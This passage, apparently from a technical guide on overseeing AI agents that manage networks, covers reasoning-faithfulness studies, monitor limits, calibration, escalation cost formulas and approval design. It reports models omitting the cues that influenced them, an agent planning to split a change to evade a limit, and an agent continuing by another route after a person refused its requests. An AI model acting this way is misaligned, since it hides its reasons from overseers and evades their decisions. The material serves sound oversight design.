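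In 2025, Anthropic ran an influential version of this test on reasoning models, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the same finding as less than 20 per cent. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning models do seem to disclose their influences more often, but the rate depends heavily on the test.

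Measured faithfulness also depends on how it is scored. *Lie to Me* extended the experiment to 12 models and scored the same outputs in two ways. A Claude Sonnet model rated 69.7 per cent of them faithful, while a pipeline of keyword matching and a smaller model rated 82.6 per cent faithful. Hints that applied social pressure went unmentioned more often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A network agent is under social pressure whenever a ticket records that a senior engineer already suspects the optics.

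An agent's preliminary reasoning can reveal influences that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 55.4 per cent of the cases, the hint appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer. In 11.8 per cent, it appeared in neither. An operator that keeps only the final answer would therefore miss most mentions of the hint.

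In the experiment most relevant to network agents, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*) gave 15 open-weight models the same cue either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool. The cues revealed the user's leanings on matters such as politics and ethics. Among answers that followed the cue, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue was in tool data. This was true of every model, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

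A network agent gets nearly all its information through tools. If the same pattern holds for network agents, their reasoning will be least complete about the logs, tickets and port descriptions that matter most. This is an inference, because a political preference is not much like an error counter, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves instead of letting the models choose them.

Other studies find unfaithful explanations without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source text. In 65 per cent of its reasoning chains on one group of texts, a Claude model argued that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. The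 reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced its assigned task with another.

### The case for reading it anyway

OpenAI defends reading a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measure whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, which is less demanding than requiring the reasoning to reveal everything that influenced the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that most frontier reasoning models are "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning made misbehaviour easier to detect.

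Gema and colleagues found less benefit from adding the reasoning in their setting. For cues in tool data, it did not detectably help GPT-5.6-Luna, the newer of their two monitors. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because an agent may need to write out many steps to plan how to break a rule, but it can lean slightly towards one answer without writing any. Neither comparison involved a gate that reads live counters and computes where traffic will go, so OpenAI's result supports adding a monitor that reads the reasoning, but not removing the gate.

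The evidence supports using an agent's written reasoning to detect problems, but not to rule them out. If an agent writes that it will split a change in two to avoid a limit, software should stop it, regardless of any other evidence. Reasoning that shows no problem is much weaker evidence that a change is safe, because it may omit what influenced the agent's decision.

An operator should also repeat any readability tests when it changes models. Guan and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile under different training methods. OpenAI now publishes monitorability results in the documents that accompany its frontier reasoning models, but those results will not automatically transfer to network management. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) observes that faithfulness tests remain tied to particular tasks and that improvements on one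 measure may not carry over to another.

### Evidence from cloud faults

None of those experiments concerned network faults. The closest evidence comes from cloud computing, where an agent also has to trace symptoms through connected components. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 754 recorded faults, which the models investigated with diagnostic tools. For each fault, experts had listed the observations needed to confirm the cause, allowing for different ways to reach it.

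In one case, a currency service had stopped working because it sent requests only to programs labelled "production", and its own programs lacked that label. To confirm this, an agent had to see that the service had no destinations, that it required the label, and that the label was missing. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that names the right cause after making only the first two observations, and so has not ruled out other explanations.

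GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached the right diagnosis in 68 per cent of cases on each of two test systems. It did so without complete evidence in 33.1 per cent of all cases on one system and 29.4 per cent on the other, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked full support.

| Model and test system | Right when the evidence was complete | Right when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 90% | 54% |
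| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 61% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 54% | 6% |

Both models diagnosed faults much better when the evidence was complete. Some of that difference may arise because simpler faults are easier both to document and to diagnose. The smaller model, Qwen3-14B, was still wrong in around four out of ten cases with complete evidence, so a full trace doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

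In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied how six open models reasoned about 48,000 simulated cloud failures, using GPT-5 to label faults in the reasoning. The models often supported their conclusions poorly, for example by inventing evidence or naming causes that came after their supposed effects. When a model fixed on an early idea, repeated itself, picked evidence arbitrarily or failed to update its view, it was at least 45 per cent less likely to diagnose the failure correctly than when that fault was absent. The models are weaker than those now available, but an operator can treat these four faults in an agent's reasoning as warning signs.

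### What a stated 95 per cent is worth

Confidence scores appeal to operators because software can compare them with a threshold. RCR Wireless News reports that Cisco counts confidence scoring among the foundations of trust in autonomous networks. A score is useful only if calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given 95 per cent confidence are right about 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose an agent reports 95 per cent confidence in each of 200 diagnoses, and 170 turn out to be right, which is 85 per cent. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since this result is consistent with a true rate between about 79 and 89 per cent. An operator that set a threshold of 95 per cent would let all 200 diagnoses through and expect 10 to be wrong, but 30 are.

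Raising the threshold to 96 per cent would not help, because it would stop all 200 cases in which the agent reported 95, including the 170 correct ones. The operator could instead recalibrate by having software convert this agent's "95" to 85. None of the 200 would then pass a threshold of 95 either, but the confidence figure would match the agent's accuracy in those cases.

Bilal and colleagues give a standard measure of the problem, the expected calibration error:

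ECE = Σ (|B| ÷ n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Each group B contains |B| diagnoses with similar stated confidence, out of n diagnoses in total. Here there is one group, so the error is |0.85 − 0.95| = 0.10.

A low average calibration error can hide large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose that 100 of the diagnoses were for optical faults, with 98 correct, and 100 were for routing faults, with 72 correct. The recalibrated score of 85 is correct on average but far too low for optical faults and far too high for routing faults. The operator needs separate figures for each kind of fault, but the rare, serious kinds will have the fewest past cases. Even 20 correct diagnoses in a row are consistent with an error rate of nearly 14 per cent.

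Bilal and colleagues cite a system that estimates confidence in GPT-4's diagnoses of cloud incidents by retrieving similar past cases. They caution that its calibration holds only for the kinds of incident tested, and that a calibrated score doesn't authorise an agent to act on an unsupported diagnosis. The proposed repair can also be dangerous even when the diagnosis is right, so confidence in the diagnosis can't replace a check on the repair.

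They also propose measuring whether the agent stops when evidence is missing, which may suit operators better. In their invented example, an agent stops in 42 of 50 incidents that lack a necessary source of data and in 6 of 50 that have all the necessary data. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 42/50 − 6/50 = 0.72. An agent that always stopped or never stopped would score zero.

### Why agreement between runs can mislead

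An operator might run the model three times and trust a diagnosis if all three runs agree. Suppose each run is wrong 15 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, all three runs would be wrong about 3 times in 1,000 (0.15³) and all three would be right about 614 times, so a unanimous diagnosis would be wrong about half a per cent of the time.

Runs of one model on the same data rarely fail independently. Suppose that in 100 of the 1,000 faults, a misleading input, such as an outdated network map, leads every run to the same wrong answer. In the other 900, each run makes independent errors at a rate of 5.6 per cent, which keeps its overall error rate at 15 per cent. All three runs are now right about 758 times and all wrong about 100 times. A unanimous diagnosis is wrong nearly 12 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 15 per cent for a single run.

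Using a model from another company may remove some biases that runs of the same model share, but it won't correct an error in the network map. A new measurement, such as a reading from the counter at the far end of the link, can correct it. Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning, because it shows that this model doesn't reach a consistent answer from the available data.

### A fluent diagnosis that the trace contradicts

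At 02:40, the agent reports that an optical component on Eastfield's link B is failing. It says that errors began around 02:00, the incoming light has weakened and nobody has changed the configuration. It gives 96 per cent confidence and proposes restarting the port's card, which also serves forty business customers. The explanation is orderly and matches a common fault, so a tired engineer might well approve the restart.

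| Claim in the explanation | Entry in the evidence trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors began around 02:00 | The counter at the Eastfield end started rising at 01:58 | Supported |
| The incoming light has weakened | The reading was within 0.1 decibels of its usual level | Contradicted |
| Nobody has changed the configuration | The query to the change log timed out and returned nothing | Unsupported |

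In the registry entry for restarting a card, the operator requires a complete change log for the past day and either an abnormal light reading or a hardware alarm. The gate collects this evidence itself. The light is normal and there is no alarm, so the gate blocks the restart without having to interpret the agent's explanation.

When the gate repeats the failed query, the log shows that at 01:58 a technician raised the maximum packet size at the far end of the link but not at Eastfield. Eastfield's router has been discarding the larger packets and counting each one as an error. An engineer corrects the setting, and the business customers keep their service. Running the model three times on the original data might have produced three votes for the optical fault, because each run would have received the same empty reply from the change log.

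### Which decisions may rest on an explanation

The agent's explanation may make the system more cautious, but it should never be the reason for permitting a change. The table shows how that rule applies to common decisions.

| Decision | Can the explanation be enough? | Independent evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next read-only query | Yes | None, if the query is within the bounds |
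| Draft an incident summary | Yes, if marked as unverified | Links to the trace before anyone acts on it |
| Stop work or ask for a person | Yes | None |
| Make a reversible, low-harm change | No | The readings required for that action, taken by the gate |
| Make a harmful or irreversible change | No | Those readings, a measurement from a separate source, and a reviewer's approval |
| Loosen a bound | No | Records of past outcomes, and a person's decision |

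This rule delays some good repairs. An agent like GPT-5 in Wang and colleagues' test would often identify the right cause but still have to wait while software collected the missing evidence. In many cases the delay would be one more query, which does less harm than restarting the wrong card.

The operator can test whether its gate relies on the agent's reasoning or confidence scores by deleting them from a sample of past proposals and running the proposals through the gate again with the same network data. Every action that the gate permitted before should still pass. If one fails, the gate was relying on the deleted information, and the operator needs to find out which network reading it should have used instead.

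## Choosing to permit, block or escalate

After testing a proposed action, the gate must permit it, block it or hold it for a reviewer. If the action is on the operator's list of prohibitions, has a protected target or would break an invariant, the gate blocks it, however much good it might do. For other actions, the operator can estimate the average loss from permitting, blocking or holding the action and choose the option with the lowest loss.

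### Hard rules first

Suppose a faulty route filter is costing an operator 1,000 dollars a minute, and the agent proposes the correct filter. Smith and Pai allow no exceptions to their ban on changing routing policy, so the gate blocks the repair even though almost any estimate of costs would favour it.

Any estimate of the benefit of breaking a prohibition would depend on alarms, telemetry and the agent's diagnosis, any of which can be wrong. If an expensive enough outage could lift a prohibition, an attacker could lift it by faking alarms. A prohibition without exceptions will prolong some outages in which the agent was right, so it suits only actions that the operator never wants an agent to take.

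### Comparing the expected costs

The comparison uses six quantities. The values here are invented, and all costs are in dollars. L comes from the ratings of harm and reversibility described earlier.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action does harm | 3% |
| L | Cost of that harm | 1,500 or 100,000 |
| f | Cost of the fault for each minute it lasts | 100 or 1 |
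| t | Minutes until a reviewer decides | 15 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's time | 50 |
| r | Share of harmful actions that the reviewer fails to catch | 0.2 |

Permitting an action costs pL on average. Escalating it costs ft + c + rpL, where ft is the cost of the fault continuing while the reviewer decides, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and rpL is the average cost of harmful actions that get through anyway. Blocking it costs f times the wait for another repair, here the 240 minutes until a technician arrives.

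| Case | Permit | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible action, costly fault (L = 1,500, f = 100) | **45** | 1,559 | 24,000 |
| Irreversible action, costly fault (L = 100,000, f = 100) | 3,000 | **2,150** | 24,000 |
| Irreversible action, minor fault (L = 100,000, f = 1) | 3,000 | 665 | **240** |

In the first case, the agent proposes raising the routing metric of a failing link to move traffic off it. Waiting for a reviewer would cost 1,500 and avoid an expected harm of 45, so the gate should permit the change.

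In the second case, the agent proposes to restart a card that might not come back on. A reviewer who catches four out of five harmful restarts prevents 2,400 of the expected 3,000 in harm. That is more than the 1,550 it costs to ask, so the gate should escalate.

The third case involves the same restart, but the fault drops only an occasional packet. Waiting four hours for the technician costs 240, so there is no reason to risk the restart or wake anyone up.

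Setting the first two formulas equal gives the point at which it becomes worth asking a person rather than permitting the action:

p > (ft + c) ÷ ((1 − r) × L)

For the restart during the costly fault, this is 1,550 ÷ 80,000, or about 1.9 per cent. For the reversible change, it is 1,550 ÷ 1,200, which is more than 100 per cent, so trying the change and undoing it would cost less than waiting for a reviewer even if it were certain to go wrong.

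### Chow's reject option

The rule extends a result from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a program that classifies things, such as handwritten letters, should decline to answer. In the loss-based form that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* attributes to Chow, the program abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. In the symbols used here, that means escalating when pL > c. Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer answers instantly and never makes a mistake.

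DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same idea to language models. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. For the card restart, the agent would need to be 99.95 per cent certain to act without escalating. When the formula also includes the cost of the outage and the reviewer's mistakes, 98.1 per cent is enough. Leaving out the cost of delay would therefore send far too many urgent repairs to a person.

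### What the formulas leave out

The waiting time, t, can vary. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. If the restart had to wait behind another proposal, t might rise from 15 to 30 minutes. Escalating would then cost 3,650, which is more than permitting. They also prove that scoring each question separately can't always give the best order for answering them, because each question's best position depends on the others in the queue.

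In their model, an agent can keep looking for missing information while it waits, and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. A network agent that escalated because a log query timed out could do the same by repeating the query.

The formulas also assume that someone repairs the fault at once when a reviewer rejects a harmful action. If the fault instead ran for another 240 minutes, the correct rejections would add 576 to the average cost of escalating the restart, bringing it to 2,726. If the reviewer also rejected 2 per cent of the good restarts, that would add another 466, and permitting the restart would then have the lower average cost.

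Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, do allow for reviewers who err in both directions. They studied software that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. Sending cases to a reviewer improved accuracy only if the reviewer was right more often than the software on those cases, which in their test meant being right about 93 per cent of the time.

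Two other simplifications are that harm is all or nothing and that any action that does no harm cures the fault. The formulas therefore overvalue actions that often achieve nothing, because the operator takes the risk and may still have the fault.

### Why the chance of harm is hard to know

The hardest value to estimate is p, the chance that the restart causes harm. If p were actually 1 per cent instead of 3, permitting the restart would cost 1,000 and escalating it 1,750, which would reverse the decision. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below the 1.9 per cent threshold, the operator would need to observe about 150 restarts in a row without harm.

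That may be feasible for a common action, but not for a rare and very damaging one. If an action could cause 10 million dollars of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.019 per cent, and the operator would need about 15,500 successes in a row. At one a day, that would take 42 years, and the equipment would change many times in that time.

Yu, Liu and Zhang found this problem in real data. They assumed that missing a dangerously warm day was 100 times as bad as a review, so a prediction of safe water needed review if its chance of being wrong exceeded 1 per cent. They trained a model on 1,195 past predictions to estimate that chance. It ranked the risky predictions slightly better than the original software's confidence did. But it sent 44 per cent of days for review, against 31 per cent under Chow's rule, and its average loss was about a third higher. A model can rank risks well and still misjudge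 which ones exceed a very low threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the related theoretical point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

The operator can't rely on asking the agent for p, because a model's stated confidence needs calibrating against past outcomes. Models also differ in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and measured the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, although both came from the same company and generation. Swapping one for the other could therefore greatly change the number of escalations, even if the operator's rules stayed the same.

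They also trained a small model to work through the cost comparison step by step. When the prompt stated the model's accuracy, the model chose correctly in every test except one borderline case. When the prompt omitted it, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time. The model learned the arithmetic easily but still needed a reliable value for p.

Operators therefore tend to use categorical rules, such as "a reviewer must approve every card restart". Engineers can do the cost comparison in advance, using a pessimistic value for p, and turn the result into a category that the gate looks up. For severe and irreversible harm, the threshold is usually lower than any value of p the operator could demonstrate, so in practice the agent always has to ask.

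Categories also avoid a weakness of the formula, which increasingly favours permitting as the queue for reviewers grows. If the gate recalculated the formula for each proposal, a flood of trivial requests could lead it to permit a dangerous one. But categories are crude, so even a restart that would affect no customers that night has to wait for a person.

### What goes to a person

Smith and Pai's draft has seven escalation triggers:

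- The model recommends involving a person.
- The agent has used up its retries on a fault.
- The agent has used up its hourly allowance of changes and faults remain.
- A proposed action exceeds the highest risk level that the agent may take alone.
- Routing is reconverging.
- A repair made things worse and the software rolled it back.
- Part of the agent's own system has failed.

Only the risk-level trigger always gives the reviewer a specific action to approve. With the other triggers, the reviewer often receives a fault that the agent has stopped trying to fix. Taking over a diagnosis is likely to take much longer than approving a change, so the operator should use a different value of t for each.

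Ma and colleagues propose escalating to a human when an agent meets an ambiguous situation, when policies conflict, or when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Operators can also designate actions that always need approval. A policy conflict is the most dependable of these triggers because the gate can detect it without the agent's help. For example, one rule might require a site to keep two working links while another requires the operator to shut down any port with a known security flaw. Ambiguity is less dependable because an agent that has confidently misread a fault won't find it ambiguous.

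Schemes written for AI agents in general put more weight on irreversibility. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. The scheme in *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) escalates an action if it is prohibited or irreversible, or if it is unclear whether the action is permitted. In one example, a supermarket chain's agent is about to place a $45,000 order. The order goes to a manager because it can't be undone and exceeds a $10,000 limit.

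| Situation | Smith and Pai | Ma and colleagues | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Bandara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Escalate if also high-risk | Escalate if the operator designates it | Escalate | Escalate |
| Uncertainty | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Forbidden action | Reject | Depends on the operator's policy | Escalate | Escalate |

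Governments give similar advice. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from national cyber-security agencies, also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

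A rule that escalates every irreversible action is too broad for a network, because a person would have to review each request to clear an error counter. An operator can avoid this by rating harm separately from reversibility.

Rejecting forbidden actions is safer than escalating them. If a tired reviewer can approve a forbidden action, the prohibition is only a requirement for approval. Rejection also keeps these proposals out of the reviewer's queue. If the agent has no permitted way left to repair a network fault, the software should alert a person to the fault without offering the forbidden action for approval.

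*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes several degrees of oversight instead of a yes-or-no decision. An agent might act alone, prepare a draft for a person to confirm, or remain blocked until a person authorises the action. The last two are both forms of escalation, but an operator could require a more senior person to authorise a blocked action than to confirm a draft.

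There is little evidence for choosing among these schemes. Bandara and colleagues tested theirs on only four supply-chain scenarios. Bilal and colleagues found in their survey that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete for agents that change configuration.

### When waiting makes the outage worse

When it is unclear whether an action would help, Smith and Pai require the agent to do nothing and escalate. They argue that leaving a fault in place until a person responds generally does less harm than making an incorrect repair.

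That is a reasonable default for a stable fault, but some outages get worse while the software is paging people. Suppose the fault that prompts the card restart costs 100 dollars a minute at first, and the rate doubles every 15 minutes as diverted traffic overloads other links. The table compares a familiar restart, which has a 3 per cent chance of causing harm, with one the agent is unsure about, which has a 20 per cent chance.

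| Choice | Cost if p = 3% | Cost if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Permit at once | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Escalate, reply after 15 minutes | 2,150 | 5,550 |
| Escalate, reply after 30 minutes | 5,150 | 8,550 |
| Escalate, reply after 60 minutes | 23,150 | 26,550 |

For the uncertain restart, waiting is right even in a worsening outage, provided somebody replies within half an hour. After an hour of silence, waiting has done more harm than acting would have. For the familiar restart, waiting is right for only about 19 minutes. Smith and Pai's argument therefore depends on how quickly people respond, but their rule sets no limit on the wait.

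A quick reply doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause of the database fault. After they repaired it, the system that manages AWS's servers tried to re-establish contact with all of them. The work took so long that requests timed out and rejoined the queue, so the system made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

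An agent might have acted sooner, but it would also have been guessing, so speed alone is a weak argument for letting an agent attempt a risky repair. Faults that take experienced engineers hours to understand are often unfamiliar, and an agent's chance of doing harm is also high with such faults.

A better answer is for a person to approve a few holding actions in advance, when the network is quiet. These are narrow, reversible changes that slow the damage but don't fix the fault, such as moving traffic off a failing link or limiting how many phones can register at once. The agent can use them while a reviewer considers the risky repair, though the gate still checks each use against the current state of the network.

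### Changes while routing reconverges

Smith and Pai ban changes while routers recalculate their paths, to stop the agent from interfering with the network's own recovery. Two large outages support this.

In January 2023, Microsoft lost connectivity across much of its global network. *Service Disruption in all regions* (2023), a notice from LeanIX, which relied on Microsoft's cloud, reproduces Microsoft's review. An engineer adding capacity in Madrid ran a command that unexpectedly made routers throughout the network recompute their paths. Monitoring alerted the on-call engineers within five minutes, but nobody told the engineer in Madrid, who ran the same command on a second router 33 minutes after the first and caused another wave of disruption. A ban on changes while routers were recomputing their paths would have stopped the second command if it had covered the engineer's tools.

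The AWS outage provides similar evidence about automation. Health checks began testing new servers before the servers had received their network settings, so the results alternated between failure and success. This caused automatic failover to take working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m., which resolved the connection errors.

But the Microsoft outage also shows the danger of leaving automated systems paused for too long. Routing had recovered by 09:25 UTC, but the systems that remove unhealthy devices and spread traffic efficiently were still paused. Some customers continued to lose packets until staff restarted those systems by hand, and recovery was complete only at 12:43, more than three hours later.

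Smith and Pai's ban depends on current routing alarms, so it should end when the alarms do. But reconvergence also triggers an escalation, after which the agent cannot retry the same repair until a person allows it or the fault clears and returns. The draft leaves open whether this rule covers a repair the agent held back and never tried. If it does, the agent could stay idle long after the network has settled, as Microsoft's systems did.

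The ban can also block the repair that would end the instability. When a link repeatedly fails and recovers, routers have to recalculate their routes each time, and those recalculations can trigger the alarms that activate the ban. Turning off the link's port would let the network settle, but the ban prevents the agent from doing so.

AWS chose a narrower remedy for its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. It has turned failover back on and is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. An operator could similarly make one exception to the ban and let the agent turn off a port that has gone up and down five times in ten minutes, if a stable path remains. All other changes would wait, and the ban would lift automatically once routing had been stable for a set time.

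### Defaults when something fails

The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when the gate, the model or the reviewer gives no usable answer.

| Failure | What happens to the proposed action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The gate crashes or a test returns an error | Block | Alert engineers, who use their own access |
| The gate can't read the log of recent changes | Block, as if the rate limit were used up | Alert engineers |
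| The software can't parse the model's answer | There is no valid action to run | Hand the fault to a person |
| The software can't reach the model | There is no new proposal | Keep monitoring and sending alerts |
| No alert can reach a person | Block | Monitor only |
| The reviewer doesn't reply | Hold, then block at the deadline | Try the next person |

Smith and Pai recommend that the gate always assume the more restrictive answer when an error occurs. If the software can't determine whether a target is protected, it treats the target as protected. If it can't consult the action registry, it treats the action as unregistered. Zagarella applies the same principle to records of past checks. If a record fails its integrity test, the software must count every check in it as a failure.

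The enforcement point should run a command only after receiving a valid permit from the gate. If it ran every command the gate didn't block, a gate crash would let every command through.

If the agent can't send notifications, Smith and Pai let it keep monitoring but not make repairs. However, a large outage can also cut off notifications, which stops the agent from making repairs when the operator most needs help. When Rogers's network failed, its own employees lost phone service. An operator can reduce this risk by also sending alerts over another company's network.

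Smith and Pai's rule of escalating every unparseable answer is safe, but it seems excessive to call an engineer over a missing bracket. An operator could have the software query the model once more before escalating, and count the extra query towards the query limit.

The draft is least complete on what happens when a reviewer doesn't reply. The software waits for approval, with no deadline. Ma and colleagues add a configurable chain that passes the request from one designated person to the next. For the card restart during the steady fault, escalating stops being better than permitting after 23.5 minutes, which is a sensible guide to how fast the chain should move. The gate might page the on-call engineer at 02:00, a second engineer at 02:08 and the duty manager at 02:16. If nobody has replied by 02:24, the proposal expires and the gate blocks it. If someone wants to approve the restart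 after that, the agent has to submit it again so that the gate can test it against fresh data.

Blocking the restart at 02:24 is reasonable even though permitting it is by then the better option under the formula. The 3 per cent behind that result is only an estimate, and the reviewers' silence doesn't make the restart any safer. If silence counted as approval, anyone who could overload the reviewers or disable their pagers could get a dangerous action through. The operator can limit the harm from waiting with a holding action, such as at 02:00 rerouting any of the card's traffic that has another path.

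Some operators may still want the restart to go ahead if nobody answers, for instance at a remote site where the fault has cut off every customer. They should write that into the bounds as a separate rule, with conditions such as a minimum number of customers already offline and a spare card on site. That way, a person with authority has accepted the risk in advance, and the gate can check whether the conditions hold.

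## Making human review work

In the cost comparison above, escalating the card restart was better than permitting it because the reviewer caught four out of five harmful restarts. If the reviewer caught fewer than about 52 per cent, permitting the restart would be cheaper, because the delay from review would cost more than the mistakes review prevented. So an operator has to give reviewers enough information to spot a bad action, and few enough requests that they keep checking each one carefully.

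### What the reviewer receives

Bilal and colleagues want the reviewer to work from a fixed bundle of items instead of a chat transcript. They write the bundle as:

R = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(E))

Δ is the exact change, Pre lists the conditions that must hold before it runs, and Checks lists the required tests of policy and invariants. Canary is the staged rollout plan, which tries the change on a small part of the network first. Rollback gives the steps for undoing the change and the readings that should trigger them. Ptrs(E) are links into the evidence trace.

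Smith and Pai require an escalation to describe the fault, the actions already taken and their results, the model's analysis, the recommended next steps, the state of the device and the urgency. An engineer who has just woken up needs both this list, which mostly covers the fault, and the bundle, which covers the change.

Suppose that at 01:46 a card in Eastfield's router begins to drop 2 per cent of its packets. The card holds the port for link B and the ports of forty business customers. The agent moves link B's traffic to link A, which it may do alone, and at 02:00 it asks to restart the card. A poor request might read:

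> Eastfield link B is degraded because of a hardware fault. I have checked the configuration and the optics, and a restart is the safest way to restore full service. Confidence: 96%. Approve?

A good request for the same fault might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Restart card 3 in Eastfield's router, once. Expires at 02:24 |
| Urgency | High: forty business customers are losing 2% of their packets |
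| Effect | Those customers go offline for about 4 minutes. If the card doesn't come back, they stay offline for about 4 hours, until a technician arrives |
| Already done | 01:50: moved link B's traffic to link A. 01:53: cleared the error counters, and errors returned within a minute |
| Preconditions | Hardware alarm active since 01:46; no configuration changes in the past day |
| Checks passed | Bounds, connectivity and capacity, at 01:59. Link A is carrying 3 of its 10 gigabits per second |
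| Rollout | One card, so there is nothing to stage |
| If it goes wrong | No software can undo a restart. If the ports are still down after 5 minutes, page the technician and stop the agent |
| Evidence | Links to the alarm, the counters, the change log and the list of customers |
| Agent's explanation, unverified | Probable memory fault on the card |

The poor request leaves out the forty customers and the fact that nobody can undo the restart. The good request lets the engineer open the customer list, notice an out-of-hours clinic and phone it before the restart. The gate's software fills in every row except the last from its own data. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs an agent's tool calls, likewise requires an approval request to show that software's reason before the agent's words.

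*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers to measure how much the source of the request text matters. The models caught 30 per cent of harmful requests when they read the agent's description, and 98 per cent when trusted software wrote the request from the action itself. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the result supports having trusted software write the request but doesn't show how well an engineer would do.

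Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, such as a short command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. A request to approve a network change would have the same defect if it named only a configuration template, so it should show the lines that will change on the device.

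### Who may approve

Smith and Pai don't specify who must approve a high-risk action. One workable rule is to choose the approver by the harm rating that the gate computes for each proposal. The region's on-call engineer could approve the card restart, since at worst it cuts off forty customers. A change that might disconnect all 6,000 customers at Eastfield could also need the duty manager's approval. The rating must not fall because earlier changes went well, which is what happened at Rogers.

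The approver also needs the skill to judge the change and the authority to refuse it. An engineer who has to justify refusals to a manager, but not approvals, will soon start approving changes by default.

### Tying an approval to one action

An approval protects the network only if the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that meets both conditions. It writes the proposed action in a fixed format, stores it, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the action changes. The reviewer's phone signs the digest with a key the agent can't reach, and the gateway then runs only the stored action. If someone approved a link cost of 800 and the agent tried to use that approval for a cost of 80, the digests wouldn't match.

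Each approval also has an expiry time and works only once. The idea comes from European payment rules, under which an approval code is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. But in four of the eight agent tools where Kodathala and colleagues could check this, something could change the action after a person had approved it.

The reviewer has three possible answers.

| Answer | What the software does | What the agent may do next |
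|---|---|---|
| Approve | Repeats any test that can go out of date, then runs that action once | Check the result |
| Reject | Closes the request and records the reason | Propose a different repair, within the limits of the rejection |
| Modify | Cancels the request and sends the edited action through the gate as a new proposal | Wait for a decision on the new version |

When a reviewer modifies an action, it needs to be tested again because the edit may have introduced a mistake. The reviewer should then approve the tested version. If the action could cause severe harm, a colleague should approve it instead, so that someone other than the reviewer checks the edit.

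A reviewer needs to be able to reject one action, every action that would interrupt certain customers, or all further changes for a fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. Smith and Pai stop an agent from retrying the same repair after an escalation, but a different action can have the same effect. If the engineer refuses the restart to keep the clinic online, turning off the clinic's port would still take it offline.

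### Passing a request on

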